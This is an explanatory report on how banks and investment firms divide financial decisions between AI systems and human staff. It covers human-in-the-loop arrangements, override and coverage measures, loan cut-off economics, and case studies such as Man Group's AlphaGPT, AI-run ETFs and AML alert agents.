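# AI as adviser, people as final decision-makers in finance

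## What does it mean for AI to support a financial decision and not make it?

Financial firms make many decisions about whether to lend to a household or business, which shares to buy, and which payments to stop as possible fraud. Artificial intelligence (AI) now plays some part in many of them. In some cases, an AI system makes the decision without human review. In others, it provides a forecast, summary or proposal to inform a decision that a person then makes. This use of AI is called *decision support*. The person has the *final say*, meaning the authority to accept, change or reject the system's recommendation before it takes effect.

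AI here means two kinds of software. Predictive models learn from past records to estimate a number, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying, and lenders used them long before chatbots existed. Generative models write text and code, and agents use these models to carry out several steps of a task on their own. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), surveyed 352 financial firms and found that 75% were using or trying out classical machine learning, 71% generative AI and 52% agents. These shares may be too high, because firms that answer a survey about AI probably use it more than firms that don't. The differences between tasks are more informative. AI was in use or on trial at 183 firms for credit risk and underwriting (judging whether to lend, and on what terms) and at 176 for investment research and idea generation,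 but at only 106 for trading and portfolio work.

### The steps of a decision

A financial decision has roughly seven steps. The first is finding an idea, such as a company worth buying or a customer who might want a loan. The next three are gathering and preparing data about it, predicting what will happen, and recommending what to do. AI can do all four of these steps. A person then makes the decision. AI can carry it out, for example by moving money or sending out a contract, and can later do much of the work of reviewing the result.

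When AI proposes a financial decision and a person approves it, they divide the work much as people did in organisations long before AI. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) studied organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk of their decisions. They argued that these organisations separate proposing and carrying out a decision from approving and monitoring it. This separation controls *agency problems*, which are conflicts between an employee's incentives and the firm's interest. For example, a loan officer has an agency problem if her bonus grows with every loan she signs.

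### A loan and a share purchase

Two invented cases illustrate the steps. In the first, a bakery asks its bank for $60,000 to buy a second oven. In the second, a fund with $500 million to invest considers buying shares in a company that makes pumps.

| Step | Bakery loan: who acts | Record left | Share purchase: who acts | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the idea | The owner applies online | Dated application | AI screens 3,000 companies and lists 20 | The list and the screening criteria |
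| Gathering data | Software collects bank statements and credit history; a language model summarises them | Copies of the data as they stood that day | A language model summarises company accounts; an analyst checks the figures | Summary with links to the documents |
| Predicting | A model puts the chance of default at 11% | Score and model version | A model forecasts a return 4 points above the market's | Forecast and its margin of error |
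| Recommending | Software compares the score with a cut-off and proposes refusal | Proposal with main reasons | AI proposes a $10 million purchase | Proposal with its reasoning |
| Deciding | The loan officer approves | Her name, the time and her reason | The portfolio manager buys $5 million | Her note on the smaller stake |
| Executing | Software issues the contract and pays out | Signed contract, payment entry | An algorithm splits the order into several hundred small trades | Time and price of each trade |
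| Reviewing | Software tracks repayments; a credit committee compares officers' decisions with results | Monthly report | Software tracks the holding; a risk committee meets each quarter | Performance report |

The prediction and the recommendation look like one step on a screen, but the recommendation also depends on a cut-off. Suppose the bank earns $2,400 if the bakery repays and loses $27,000 if it defaults. Lending pays on average only when the chance of default, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*) × 2,400 > *p* × 27,000, so *p* must be below about 8.2%. The model's estimate from data is 11%, at which the bank would lose about $830 on an average loan of this kind, so the software recommends refusal. The cut-off depends on what the bank charges and how much it expects to recover from a failed bakery, and people at the bank chose or estimated those figures. An officer can therefore disagree with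 the software by doubting either the estimate or the cut-off.

This officer doubts the estimate. She visits and learns that roadworks closed the street for ten weeks last year, which explains the fall in sales. She also notices that the owner knows to the cent what each loaf costs to make. She puts the chance of default closer to 5%. At that rate the loan earns about $930 on average, and she approves it. Her decision is an *override*, a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation.

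The model had only *hard information*, meaning facts that can be recorded as data, such as income or repayment history. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, describe it as quantitative, easy to store and pass on impersonally, and independent in content of who collected it. *Soft information* is knowledge that is hard to code, such as the officer's impression of the owner. The roadworks are somewhere between the two, since the bank could have included a box for them on the form. The boundary between hard and soft information therefore depends partly on what a firm chooses to record.

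The portfolio manager, who is responsible for the fund's holdings, must choose between the AI's proposal and that of her analyst, who prefers a rival pump maker. This is *arbitration*, a person's choice among competing proposals or between a proposal and their own judgement. She sides with the AI but halves the proposed stake because the company depends heavily on one customer. Halving the stake is an override too, and a firm that counts only outright rejections will miss it.

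The table makes it easy to overlook the limits of her final say. She decides on the 20 companies on the list, but she never saw the 2,980 that the screen dropped, and she does not approve the several hundred small trades.

### What can happen between a person and a model

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. For example, a loan officer with sixty files to clear by five o'clock accepts every refusal the AI proposes and misses that one score was based on another company's accounts. The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. For example, a manager drops a forecasting model after one embarrassing loss, although its ten-year record is better than hers.

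Firms hope for *complementarity*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Suppose that out of every hundred loans approved, nine go bad when officers decide alone, six when the model decides alone, and seven when officers use the model. The model helps the officers, but the bank would have fewer bad loans if it used the model alone. Complementarity would require fewer than six bad loans per hundred, for the same amount of lending.

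The model may be less reliable than the person using it. *Model risk* is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that someone uses outside the conditions it was built for, as when a bank applies a default model built on years of low interest rates after rates have doubled. In April 2026 US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The consultancy Patomak points out in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI. At a large American bank, it would therefore apply to the model that scored the bakery but not to the one that summarised its accounts.

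### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three terms describe how involved a person is in a decision. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, Ivy, an assistant from the start-up Podium Markets AI, proposes investments, and the customer must approve every purchase and sale, according to Realtid's *Nu kommer framtidens börshandel*, a Swedish news article. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, a bank's fraud software blocks card payments at once, while an analyst watches and can release them. Under *full automation*, no person takes part in individual decisions, as when an online lender grants small loans in seconds.

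A person on the loop is useful only if there is time to step in. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* describes an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde, which held cryptocurrency. In February 2026 it tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent its entire holdings, which it valued at about a quarter of a million dollars. No brokerage account was involved, but a trading agent can carry out a misread instruction just as fast.

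The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses four levels instead of three. It separates systems that only recommend, which it calls human support, from systems that stand ready to act once a person approves. Both leave the person with the final say, but after a recommendation the person still has to write a decision, whereas a prepared action needs one click. The Centre asked 143 AI vendors for the most advanced level their products allow. The answers were almost evenly split, with 21% for human support, 29% for human in the loop, 26% for human on the loop and 24% for full automation. Among products made for finance, 60% reached one of the last two levels, against 44% of general-purpose ones. The Centre suspects that specialist products have enough built-in rules about the task to be trusted more with repetitive work such as sorting alerts. These figures describe what the products can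 do, and a bank may well buy a product that can run by itself and still have staff approve everything.

### Approving a decision and approving a rule

At quantitative funds, which choose investments by formula, people approve the rule rather than each investment. Staff might propose that each month the fund hold the 50 companies out of the 500 largest whose shares are cheapest relative to profits. They debate the rule, test it on past prices and approve it. The computer then picks the companies, and nobody reviews each choice. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* recounts that professional investors have had such tools for years and that some trade within milliseconds. At that speed, people could not approve each trade.

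Someone who approves a decision can consider anything they know about that case, while someone who approves a rule has to judge how it will do on average over cases nobody has seen yet. Under a rule, soft information about a single company cannot affect a purchase unless the fund also lets a manager override the formula. One can ask the manager who bought the pump shares why she bought them, but at the quantitative fund it makes more sense to ask the staff why they adopted the rule. Their honest answer to a complaint about one bad purchase may be that they expected the rule to make some.

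Lenders approve rules as well as individual loans. Suppose a bank's software refuses every applicant whose estimated risk of default is above 15%, accepts everyone below 5%, and sends the rest to loan officers. The officers make the final decision on those applicants, but whoever set the two limits decided all the other cases months earlier, without seeing an applicant.

People have long approved share trades in advance. The UK's former code for company insiders accepted trading plans that ran on a written formula or a computer program, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans*, and senior managers may still buy shares under standing instructions. In these cases, a person makes the decision before the trade happens, but an example from Mondaq shows that it can be hard to tell when the decision was made. An executive with a £1 million portfolio, £250,000 of it in her employer's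 shares, tells an agent to keep those shares below 25%. She then moves £200,000 of cash out of the account, which raises the shares to 31% of what remains, and the agent sells. She didn't order the sale, but her withdrawal triggered it, and if she moved the cash because she knew bad results were coming, she may have used inside information.

An ordinary formula could produce the same sale, but an agent can also be given a much looser instruction, such as to manage her exposure prudently in light of her taxes and her need for cash. Anyone with the formula and its inputs can work out the trade beforehand. Nobody can do that for an agent told to act "prudently", because it goes on exercising judgement after the person has finished. Approving such a mandate resembles hiring a manager more than making an investment decision.

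### What "a human decides" leaves open

Products for private investors already range from supporting decisions to making them. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* describes Sigma, a service at the Swedish broker Avanza in which customers choose a strategy and an algorithm picks the individual shares. At the US broker Public, customers approve each agent before it goes live. Users of Composer, which SoFi offers, set trading rules in advance, yet Composer's disclosures describe the investor as making the ultimate decision on every trade. That description is defensible if choosing a rule counts as choosing every trade that follows from it, but it does not mean that the investor reviews each trade. Finder found that all five platforms it compared put the risk of trading decisions on the customer.

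The same ambiguity exists inside banks, where staff review alerts from software that watches for money laundering. Prove AI's *Four arrangements, one name* describes four ways to handle these alerts, all called "human in the loop". An analyst may approve every alert before it closes. Software may close the low-risk alerts and pass on only the exceptions. Software may close everything while staff check a sample. Or someone may sign off on the whole batch at the end of the month, after the action has already happened. Only the first meets the definition. Prove AI sells software for auditing AI and offers no data on how common each version is, but the term is ambiguous regardless.

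It also proposes a measure called the *coverage ratio*, the share of items that a person reviewed. If software passes 4,000 of 10,000 monthly alerts to analysts, the ratio is 0.4. If an engineer then raises the threshold so that analysts see only 400, the ratio falls to 0.04. The bank's written description of its controls can stay the same because no policy has changed.

Published definitions do little to settle this question. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* covers people who give guidance or correct errors as well as people who make the final decision. American Banker's *Human-in-the-Loop*, written for finance, requires a person to "approve or review" an output before money moves, but someone who reviews an output may not be able to stop it. In its example, which is stricter than its definition, an agent prepares a cryptocurrency transfer and the owner must confirm it by hand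 on a separate device.

Even when the coverage ratio is 1.0, we know little about the reviewer. IAPP's *Human in the loop in AI risk management* asks whether the person understands the business, understands where the tool fails, and has the authority to override it or only to report problems. A junior analyst who can flag a doubtful refusal but cannot reverse it does not make the final decision, even if she reviews every file.

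## How do investment firms divide the work between AI and portfolio managers?

At most large investment firms, portfolio managers can reject any AI suggestion. Firms differ in how much work the system does before a manager sees the results, and in whether the manager reviews a single purchase or a rule that will lead to thousands. These differences depend largely on how a firm invested before it adopted AI. Quantitative teams choose investments by formula, while fundamental teams have analysts study and debate companies one at a time.

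### AlphaGPT at Man Group

Man Group, the world's largest listed hedge fund company, manages more than $225 billion. (Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people.) Its quantitative share-trading unit, Man Numeric, has a system of AI agents called AlphaGPT (*Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). AlphaGPT looks for *signals*, measurable facts that help predict which shares will outperform others. In an invented example, companies whose suppliers start demanding faster payment might tend to do badly over the next six months.

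Three AI agents share the work at Man, according to Matt, who writes the newsletter AI Street. An idea generator proposes hypotheses, and a code implementer turns each one into a working program inside the firm's own research software. An evaluator then checks whether the result is statistically significant, how much risk it carries and whether it makes economic sense. Much of the evidence comes from a *backtest*, a simulation of how a trading rule would have performed on past prices.

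People see the AI's idea only at that point. In AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*, the senior portfolio manager Ziang Fang explains that the idea goes through the same research review and investment committee as a human researcher's, and that developers read the code line by line before anyone uses it. If a signal meets the committee's thresholds, it goes into live trading, where software compares its results with the backtest and tracks how fast the signal fades. Man Group's technology chief also stressed, in WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*, that no idea passes straight from the agents into trading.

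AlphaGPT can produce a workable research idea in minutes, where a person might need days. But testing more ideas also lets more worthless ones pass by luck. If a team tests 1,000 worthless ideas and accepts any result that luck would produce only one time in twenty, about 50 will pass. A slower team that tests 40 will accept about two. The problem gets worse if researchers can reverse an idea after seeing the backtest, changing "buy these shares" to "sell them" when the first version loses money. Each worthless idea then has two chances to pass, and about 100 of the 1,000 will.

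Man Numeric forbids the reversal. AlphaGPT has to write down its hypothesis and an economic reason for it, and neither the system nor a human researcher may change the hypothesis once the backtest has begun. That rule deals with the extra 50 false signals, but only a stricter threshold or fresh data can remove the original 50. By July 2025 the committee had approved several dozen of AlphaGPT's signals for live trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*. Fang names repeated testing among the problems his team ran into, but does not say how many ideas AlphaGPT tries for each one the committee accepts. Forty approvals from 100 attempts would be impressive, but luck alone would produce forty from 800 at a one-in-twenty threshold.

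Fang also had AlphaGPT redo research on data his team had already analysed. He found that it worked much faster than the team and came up with ideas they had not considered. He thinks a colleague probably couldn't tell whether a person or the AI had found a signal, except by the AI's more consistent formatting. This is his impression, not the result of a blind test.

Fang says humans are in the loop throughout the arrangement. That is true of the research, but the committee approves rules rather than individual trades, as at other quantitative funds. In Fama and Jensen's terms, software now does part of the proposing, while the committee still does the approving and monitoring.

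The agents have a smaller role with Man Group's managers who pick investments by their own judgement. For them, the agents sift information about a company and reduce it to a few key questions. The firm's finance chief claimed in FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026) that this cuts the time for that kind of analysis by 80%, but he gave no measure of whether the questions were the right ones.

### Citadel, where the analyst goes first

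Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm, reverses the order for its fundamental teams by encouraging them to use AI to challenge their investment ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to produce investment theses, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, which draws on a Business Insider story from October 2026. A thesis is the reasoned case for buying or selling something. For example, an analyst who believes a pump maker will take customers from its rivals might write down her case first, then ask the AI for the best reasons to think she is wrong or for questions to put to the company's finance chief.

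Citadel's previous technology chief said in AI Street's *Citadel reveals AI assistant* that he did not want managers "offloading their human investment judgment to AI". Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, similarly worries about what he calls "cognitive surrender".

At Citadel, the analyst forms her own view before she sees the AI's, so the firm can compare the two and find out which was better. If she started from the AI's proposal, the firm would have no record of what she would have thought without it. But with Citadel's order, the AI cannot suggest companies that none of the analysts thought of, and suggesting such companies is AlphaGPT's main purpose.

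The line is also hard to enforce. A manager can ask a chatbot for three objections to her thesis, then ask it whether she should buy the shares. Hedgeweek reports that some Citadel teams have gone further and built AI versions of themselves that can do research independently. Choosing which facts to collect about a company already shapes a fair part of the thesis, though Citadel might distinguish research from the thesis itself. The firm also confines its agents to designated computing environments, which protects it from leaks and rogue agents but doesn't affect whether people or AI form the investment view.

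Griffin has changed his mind about AI. In October 2025, he said that generative AI made people more productive but fell short at finding alpha (returns above the market's), according to Bloomberg Government's *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets* (2025). By May 2026, he no longer dismissed it, according to *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as ‘garbage’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Citadel's guidance to fundamental teams stayed largely the same, which suggests that it doesn't rest only on doubts about what AI can do.

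HSBC Asset Management's Active Quant Equity team lets formulas choose shares but keeps language models away from those formulas, as it explains in *AI won’t pick your stocks* (2026). The team objects that a language model can write a fluent, plausible and wrong answer without giving any reliable measure of its confidence. It instead uses language models to speed up research and to turn text into numbers. In one experiment, the team measures how much business news covers themes such as inflation risk or financial stress, and how the tone shifts, to build an index of talk about recession.

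HSBC adds a new input to its formulas only if there is an economic reason to expect it to work and it improves the results of the existing inputs. If the recession index met both conditions, a language model's reading of the news would affect which shares the fund buys. Staff would not ask the model what to buy, and they could trace and test the number it contributed. The page's title is still true in that sense, though the page is marketing material and HSBC may benefit from appearing cautious.

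### Bridgewater and the funds built on agents

Bridgewater Associates, another of the largest hedge fund firms, has a unit called AIA Labs and a fund of about $2 billion that relies on AI. Bridgewater's chief executive said in March 2025 that the fund earned returns unrelated to those of the firm's human investors. Matt describes one of the unit's systems, the AIA Forecaster, which predicts events. Some agents search selected news sources, others produce forecasts and debate them, and a supervisor agent settles their disagreements. A statistical step then corrects the final forecast for systematic error. The system did as well on standard tests as superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

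The supervisor agent settles disagreements among the other agents, which is the portfolio manager's job in most firms. If three agents put the chance of an interest rate cut at 30%, 50% and 85%, and the supervisor settles on 55%, a manager who sees only that figure will treat the cut as about as likely as not. She would learn more from seeing all three estimates, because one agent may have found something the other two missed. Whether she has a meaningful final say depends partly on whether her screen shows the disagreement.

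Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that Bridgewater's dashboards require a portfolio manager to sign off on any trade the system suggests. He names no source. His account fits the chief executive's remark only if managers seldom change what the system proposes, since frequent overrides would probably make the fund's returns look more like the managers' own. Sury also describes the hedge fund firm D.E. Shaw, where individual trading desks build their own AI tools and a central team logs the prompts and enforces rules on which models the desks may use.

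Some new hedge funds have so few staff that AI agents do nearly all the research. Hedgeweek, citing Bloomberg, reports that these agents screen companies, analyse earnings and recommend investments, and a human portfolio manager makes the final decision. The appeal is that a handful of people can follow as many companies as a large firm.

The manager's time then becomes the limit. If her agents recommend 40 investments a day, she has at most 12 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. If she wants to spend two hours on each serious decision, she can make only four and needs some way to discard the other 36. The obvious way is to use the agents' own ranking, but then the agents make most of the rejections.

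Most investment firms seem to have divided the work between people and AI by habit. Ninety One, an asset manager in London and Cape Town, is developing agents that shadow its analysts and imitate how they assess markets, according to Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI*. It wants to learn where people add the most value and where AI has an edge.

Morningstar, which rates investment funds, offers two technical reasons why generative AI rarely makes the final decision. One is that a language model may give different answers to the same question, so a firm cannot rerun it over past years and get a stable record. The other is *look-ahead bias*. The training data of a model trained on internet text up to 2025 covers what happened in 2023, so a test of how well it would have chosen shares that year is of little use. Sury's students saw this in class when their language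 model "predicted" the chip maker Nvidia's rise in 2023 almost perfectly, then failed on data from after its training ended.

Both reasons concern whether a model's skill can be proven, and a model could be a good investor even if nobody can test it on the past. Portfolio managers can't be tested on the past either, because they remember what happened, so firms hire them on their live records. Firms could build such a record for a language model by saving its recommendations each day, but the model will be obsolete by the time they have three years of results.

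### Funds that leave the decision to AI

A few funds let AI choose their investments instead of a manager. In summer 2026, Ai Funds launched HIAI, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange). Its model, BAILA, reviews the portfolio weekly and holds roughly 40 to 60 of the 1,000 most heavily traded American shares, according to Webull's *AI Does the Stock-Picking in this New ETF*. It chooses which shares to hold, how much of each, and how much of the fund to keep in cash when risk looks high. BAILA uses more than 30 years of market history and Bayesian probability, a method for revising an estimate as new evidence comes in.

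Tal Schwartz, the chief executive, told The Daily Upside in *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* that in most products that call themselves AI-powered, the AI suggests and a person decides, whereas BAILA makes the decisions. He compares two products that investors can already buy. Funds with human managers may beat the market, but their results vary widely, while low-cost index funds hold the whole market and so cannot beat it. He expects AI-managed funds to become a standard third choice, just as index funds became standard after years in which most professionals thought them eccentric.

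The company also argues that BAILA compares present conditions with past ones and acts on the result systematically, without a human manager's emotional biases (AI Magazine, *Ai Funds Launches BAILA® 3.0*). A manager who can override a model is most likely to do so when falling prices frighten her, and those may be the worst overrides. A fund without overrides may be easier to judge, too. If a manager steps in now and then, three years of returns mix her judgement with the model's, and investors can't tell which they are paying for. Advisers whose clients use BAILA portfolios also get more time for financial planning.

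Don Cody, founder of Global Macro Asset Management, replies that AI can generate a hundred strategies in a day but cannot identify which will survive an unprecedented market change. This is a real problem for a model that works by matching the present with the past, but people face it too. Cody's reply would be stronger if he showed that managers handle such changes better. The comparison with index funds seems to me weaker than the argument about temperament. Index funds spread largely because they cost a few hundredths of a percent a year, whereas HIAI charges 0.87%.

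The fund had only $0.51 million in assets on 25 August 2026, according to Pensions & Investments' *HIAI*, and at that size the fee would bring in about $4,400 a year. Ai Funds has more experience than this suggests. Advisers have used BAILA portfolios since 2019 and have placed hundreds of millions of dollars in them, though in those cases an adviser stands between the model and the client.

People still have a role in HIAI. Staff at Ai Funds chose the list of 1,000 shares, the number of holdings and the weekly timetable. According to Pluang's *New AI-managed ETFs launch* (2026), an automated summary of a Forbes article, human oversight remains part of the process, but it is unclear what the overseers may change. Man Numeric differs in what people have approved. Its committee examines each signal and the economic reason for it, whereas Ai Funds staff approved a model that reassesses the market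 every week.

The limits of oversight are clearer at AIUP, a fund from the firm FINQ. Its model ranks every company in the S&P 500 daily, and the fund holds the 14 to 20 highest. The firm managing the portfolio watches the model for technical problems but does not alter its output, according to ETF Database's *AIUP insight report*. The human is on the loop, but with little scope to step in. If a company split each share in two and the model treated the halved price as a crash, the overseer could correct the error. But if police arrested the company's chief executive, the model would still be working as designed, so the overseer would have to leave the shares alone until the ranking changed.

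Funds that let software choose their investments are older than the present wave of AI. The Canadian firm Horizons launched one called MIND years ago, according to Morningstar's *Horizons starts up its self-driving ETF*. Another, QRFT, whose model picked large American companies, closed in July 2026, according to Ultumus' *New ETF Listings*.

### How common is each arrangement?

Estimates of AI use in investing range from 0.3% to 95%, depending on who counts and what they count. The lowest is in *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA. The highest is in *Charting the course*, from AIMA, the trade body for hedge funds and similar firms. Morningstar has also made an estimate, as has the investment consultancy Mercer in *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026).

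| Who counted | What they counted | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMA | 44,000 EU funds, past and present | Searched 825,000 fund documents, then read the mentions of AI | 145 funds stated that they use AI to invest |
| Morningstar | About 3,200 strategies that it rates | Searched text by meaning; interviewed managers from January to April 2026 | Fewer than 20 firms with meaningful integration |
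| Mercer | 131 asset managers worldwide | Survey, February 2026 | 55% had integrated AI in at least one investment process, 27% were piloting it, 18% had done neither |
| AIMA | 150 fund managers | Survey, first half of 2025 | 95% used generative AI at work, 46% to improve investment research, 3% to optimise portfolios |

Different units explain a large part of the gap. If one of a firm's 100 funds used AI to read company accounts, Mercer would count the firm as having integrated AI, while ESMA would count at most one fund in 100. The 145 funds in ESMA's total came from only 86 management companies. Morningstar used a stricter test than either, looking for firms in which AI is a core part of how they invest. Most of those it found, such as BlackRock, AQR and Goldman Sachs, had long had strong quantitative teams.

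ESMA's method also misses informal use. Its staff searched fund documents in 22 languages for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and excluded funds that only buy shares in AI companies. These documents describe a fund's strategy, so they need not mention a manager who asks a chatbot to summarise an annual report. ESMA acknowledges this, and only one fund in its sample mentioned generative AI. Its count of active funds also stops in early 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and covers few hedge funds. ESMA cites a similar search of American mutual funds, which found that 103 of 44,582 declared using AI.

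Small differences in a question can change a survey's results a lot. In AIMA's survey, 46% of managers said they use generative AI to enhance investment research, but fewer than a third of the same managers ticked investment research and data analytics in a list of possible uses. ESMA cites a 2024 Mercer survey in which 54% of managers used AI in their strategies or research, and Mercer's 2026 figure was 55%. So little change would be odd after two years of rapid progress. The later question was probably stricter, because Mercer put pilots in a separate group.

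Managers also have reasons to exaggerate their use of AI. AIMA surveyed 18 large investors, and 60% said they would be more likely to invest with a manager that spends a meaningful part of its budget on generative AI. Nearly all of the more than 300 asset management firms that Morningstar's analysts review claim to use AI in some form. Morningstar attributes these claims to the lack of a regulatory definition, the incentive to look modern, and *AI washing*, in which a firm presents basic automation as AI.

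ESMA found little AI washing in the documents it read. The two findings are consistent if managers claim more in sales meetings than in documents that regulators read. In *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, Mercer advises investors to ask where in the process AI is used, since "we use AI" can mean anything from simple automation to models that influence live portfolios.

The sources agree much more on who decides. Only 5% of the 131 firms in Mercer's survey gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades (Mercer's advice page gives 6%). The most common uses were finding ideas, processing unstructured data and generating signals, and far fewer firms used AI to build portfolios or execute trades. In AIMA's survey, too, only 3% used generative AI to optimise portfolios. ESMA judged that AI mainly drove decisions in about 44 of its 145 funds (30%), which held only 5%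 of the group's assets. It acknowledges that this classification was partly subjective. For example, it counted a fund that chose shares mainly through an AI scoring model, but not one that used machine learning "to help identify" promising shares.

Mercer's term "semi-autonomous" is loose and might include a system that prepares trades for a manager to approve. Mercer's earlier survey, from 2024, distinguished the cases more clearly. More than half of the teams that had integrated AI said its analysis informed their decisions without determining them, and a fifth said it proposed decisions they could override, according to Money Management's *‘How, not if’ for AI usage by fund managers*. Investors who spoke with S&P Global in 2026 likewise mostly used AI to summarise research, search documents and follow the news, and they checked its output against other data.

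All of these answers come from managers' own accounts or their firms' documents. A manager could truthfully say that she makes the final decision whether she accepted every one of the AI's proposals last year or rejected half of them.

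## How do lenders and banks divide the work between models and staff?

Large banks usually let software settle the clear cases and send the rest to staff, because they may have thousands of loan applications and suspicious payments to deal with in a day. Even a portfolio manager with 40 proposals a day has too little time to study them all.

### How a loan application reaches a person

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how lending works in the American car loan market, where dealers arrange about 90% of loans. The dealer can send the buyer's application to several lenders at once, with her income, her rent or mortgage payments and the proposed terms. Each lender generally orders a report from one of three national credit bureaus. The report includes a general credit score (the FICO score) if the buyer has borrowed enough before. Lenders also use scoring formulas from outside companies.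 The buyer's credit risk and the terms of the deal put her in a tier, which determines what she pays.

Software usually assesses applications first, using two cut-offs, and refers those that fall between them to an underwriter, an employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms.

Khoei studied car loans made since 2017, using the records that US rules require when lenders bundle these loans and sell them to investors. Some lenders automate much of their lending, while others still rely mainly on people. Within a lender, the share of loans that software approves jumps at particular credit scores, mostly fairly high ones, but not from none to all. A buyer with an excellent score might still go to an underwriter if, say, she wants to borrow more than the car is worth. The records cover only loans that lenders made, so they don't show how many refusals came from software. The scoring models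 also predate today's AI agents.

### A thousand applications and two cut-offs

Suppose 1,000 small businesses like the bakery each ask for $60,000, and the bank's model is right on average within each risk band.

| Model's estimate of default risk | Applications | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | 300 | 6 | 294 |
| 3% to 5% | 200 | 8 | 192 |
| 5% to 8% | 150 | 9 | 141 |
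| 8% to 15% | 150 | 18 | 132 |
| 15% to 25% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Over 25% | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The bank starts by approving everyone below 5% and refusing everyone above 15%. Underwriters decide the other 300 cases. The next table shows what happens when the bank moves a cut-off.

| Approve below / refuse above | Software approves | Underwriters decide | Software refuses | Defaulters that software approves | Good borrowers that software refuses |
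|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 15% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 14 | 140 |
| 3% / 15% | 300 | 500 | 200 | 6 | 140 |
| 8% / 15% | 650 | 150 | 200 | 23 | 140 |
| 5% / 25% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 14 | 60 |
| 8% / 8% | 650 | 0 | 350 | 23 | 272 |

Lowering the approval cut-off from 5% to 3% sends underwriters another 200 loan applications, only eight of which would end in default. On the bakery's figures, the bank earns $2,400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $27,000 on one that fails. At $200 per review, checking these applications costs $40,000. The bank would recover that cost if the underwriters caught two of the eight defaulters and turned away no more than five of the 192 good borrowers.

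Raising the refusal cut-off from 15% to 25% gives underwriters 100 more files to review, and 80 of those applicants would repay. But one failed loan loses as much as eleven good ones earn. If an underwriter approved 20 borrowers who repaid and one who defaulted, the bank would earn $21,000, just above the $20,000 cost of the reviews.

A review is most useful when an applicant's risk is near 8.2%, where these loans break even, because a small piece of new information can change the right decision. For an applicant at 2%, the underwriter would have to learn something that quadrupled the risk to change the decision. The last row of the table shows a policy with a single cut-off and no reviews. Some lenders work this way, and one Chinese lender tried it before returning the final say to its loan officers.

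The two cut-offs also produce different errors. A bank learns that its approval cut-off is too loose when borrowers stop paying, but it gets no such evidence when its refusal cut-off is too tight and turns away people who would have repaid. The law may entitle a refused applicant to reasons, but giving them won't show the bank whether she would have repaid. A bank that adjusts its cut-offs only by studying its losses will notice the 14 bad loans but not the 140 lost customers, unless it deliberately lends to a few applicants whom its software would refuse.

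The number of underwriters also limits the size of the middle band. At three hours a file, the first setting needs 900 underwriter hours and the second 1,500. During the Covid pandemic, when past data became a poor guide to who would repay, car lenders that used both software and underwriters shifted loan decisions toward the underwriters. Khoei found that the shift was modest because underwriters had little spare time and hiring more was slow. A bank that wants people to review more cases when its model becomes unreliable therefore has to employ more underwriters than it needs in ordinary years.

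### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

Fraud and money-laundering checks start with an alert instead of an application. Fraud software often has to act before staff can review a payment, because a fraudster can empty an account in minutes. But a money-laundering case can take days, since the bank has to decide whether to report a customer to the authorities.

The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) describes the usual steps in anti-money laundering (AML) work. Software raises an alert and the bank sorts it by urgency. An analyst then collects identity documents, account history, device and login records, and any previous alerts, and writes down her reasoning. Finally, the bank closes the case, escalates it or files a suspicious activity report, which in Britain goes to the National Crime Agency.

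FIS (2026), which sells banking software, cites an estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts are false. On that estimate, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right at least 90% of the time. To judge its analysts or an AI agent, a bank therefore needs to know how many of the 50 to 100 genuine cases in every 1,000 alerts they catch, rather than how often they are right.

Banks find it hard to learn how many money launderers they miss. A lender sees which loans go bad, but a bank may lose no money on a launderer it misses until a regulator notices. In 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling Bank around €34 million over failings in its financial crime controls. For several years, Starling had checked customers against only part of the UK sanctions list.

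AI agents now do much of the investigation after a money-laundering alert. FIS built one with the AI company Anthropic, and Amalgamated Bank in the US is deploying it. The agent compares the flagged activity with the customer's usual activity to distinguish, for example, a shop's seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits kept just below the reporting threshold. It then gathers the evidence, links each statement to its source record and recommends what to do. According to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026), an analyst must confirm each case before it closes, and Amalgamated says its investigators remain accountable for the outcome.

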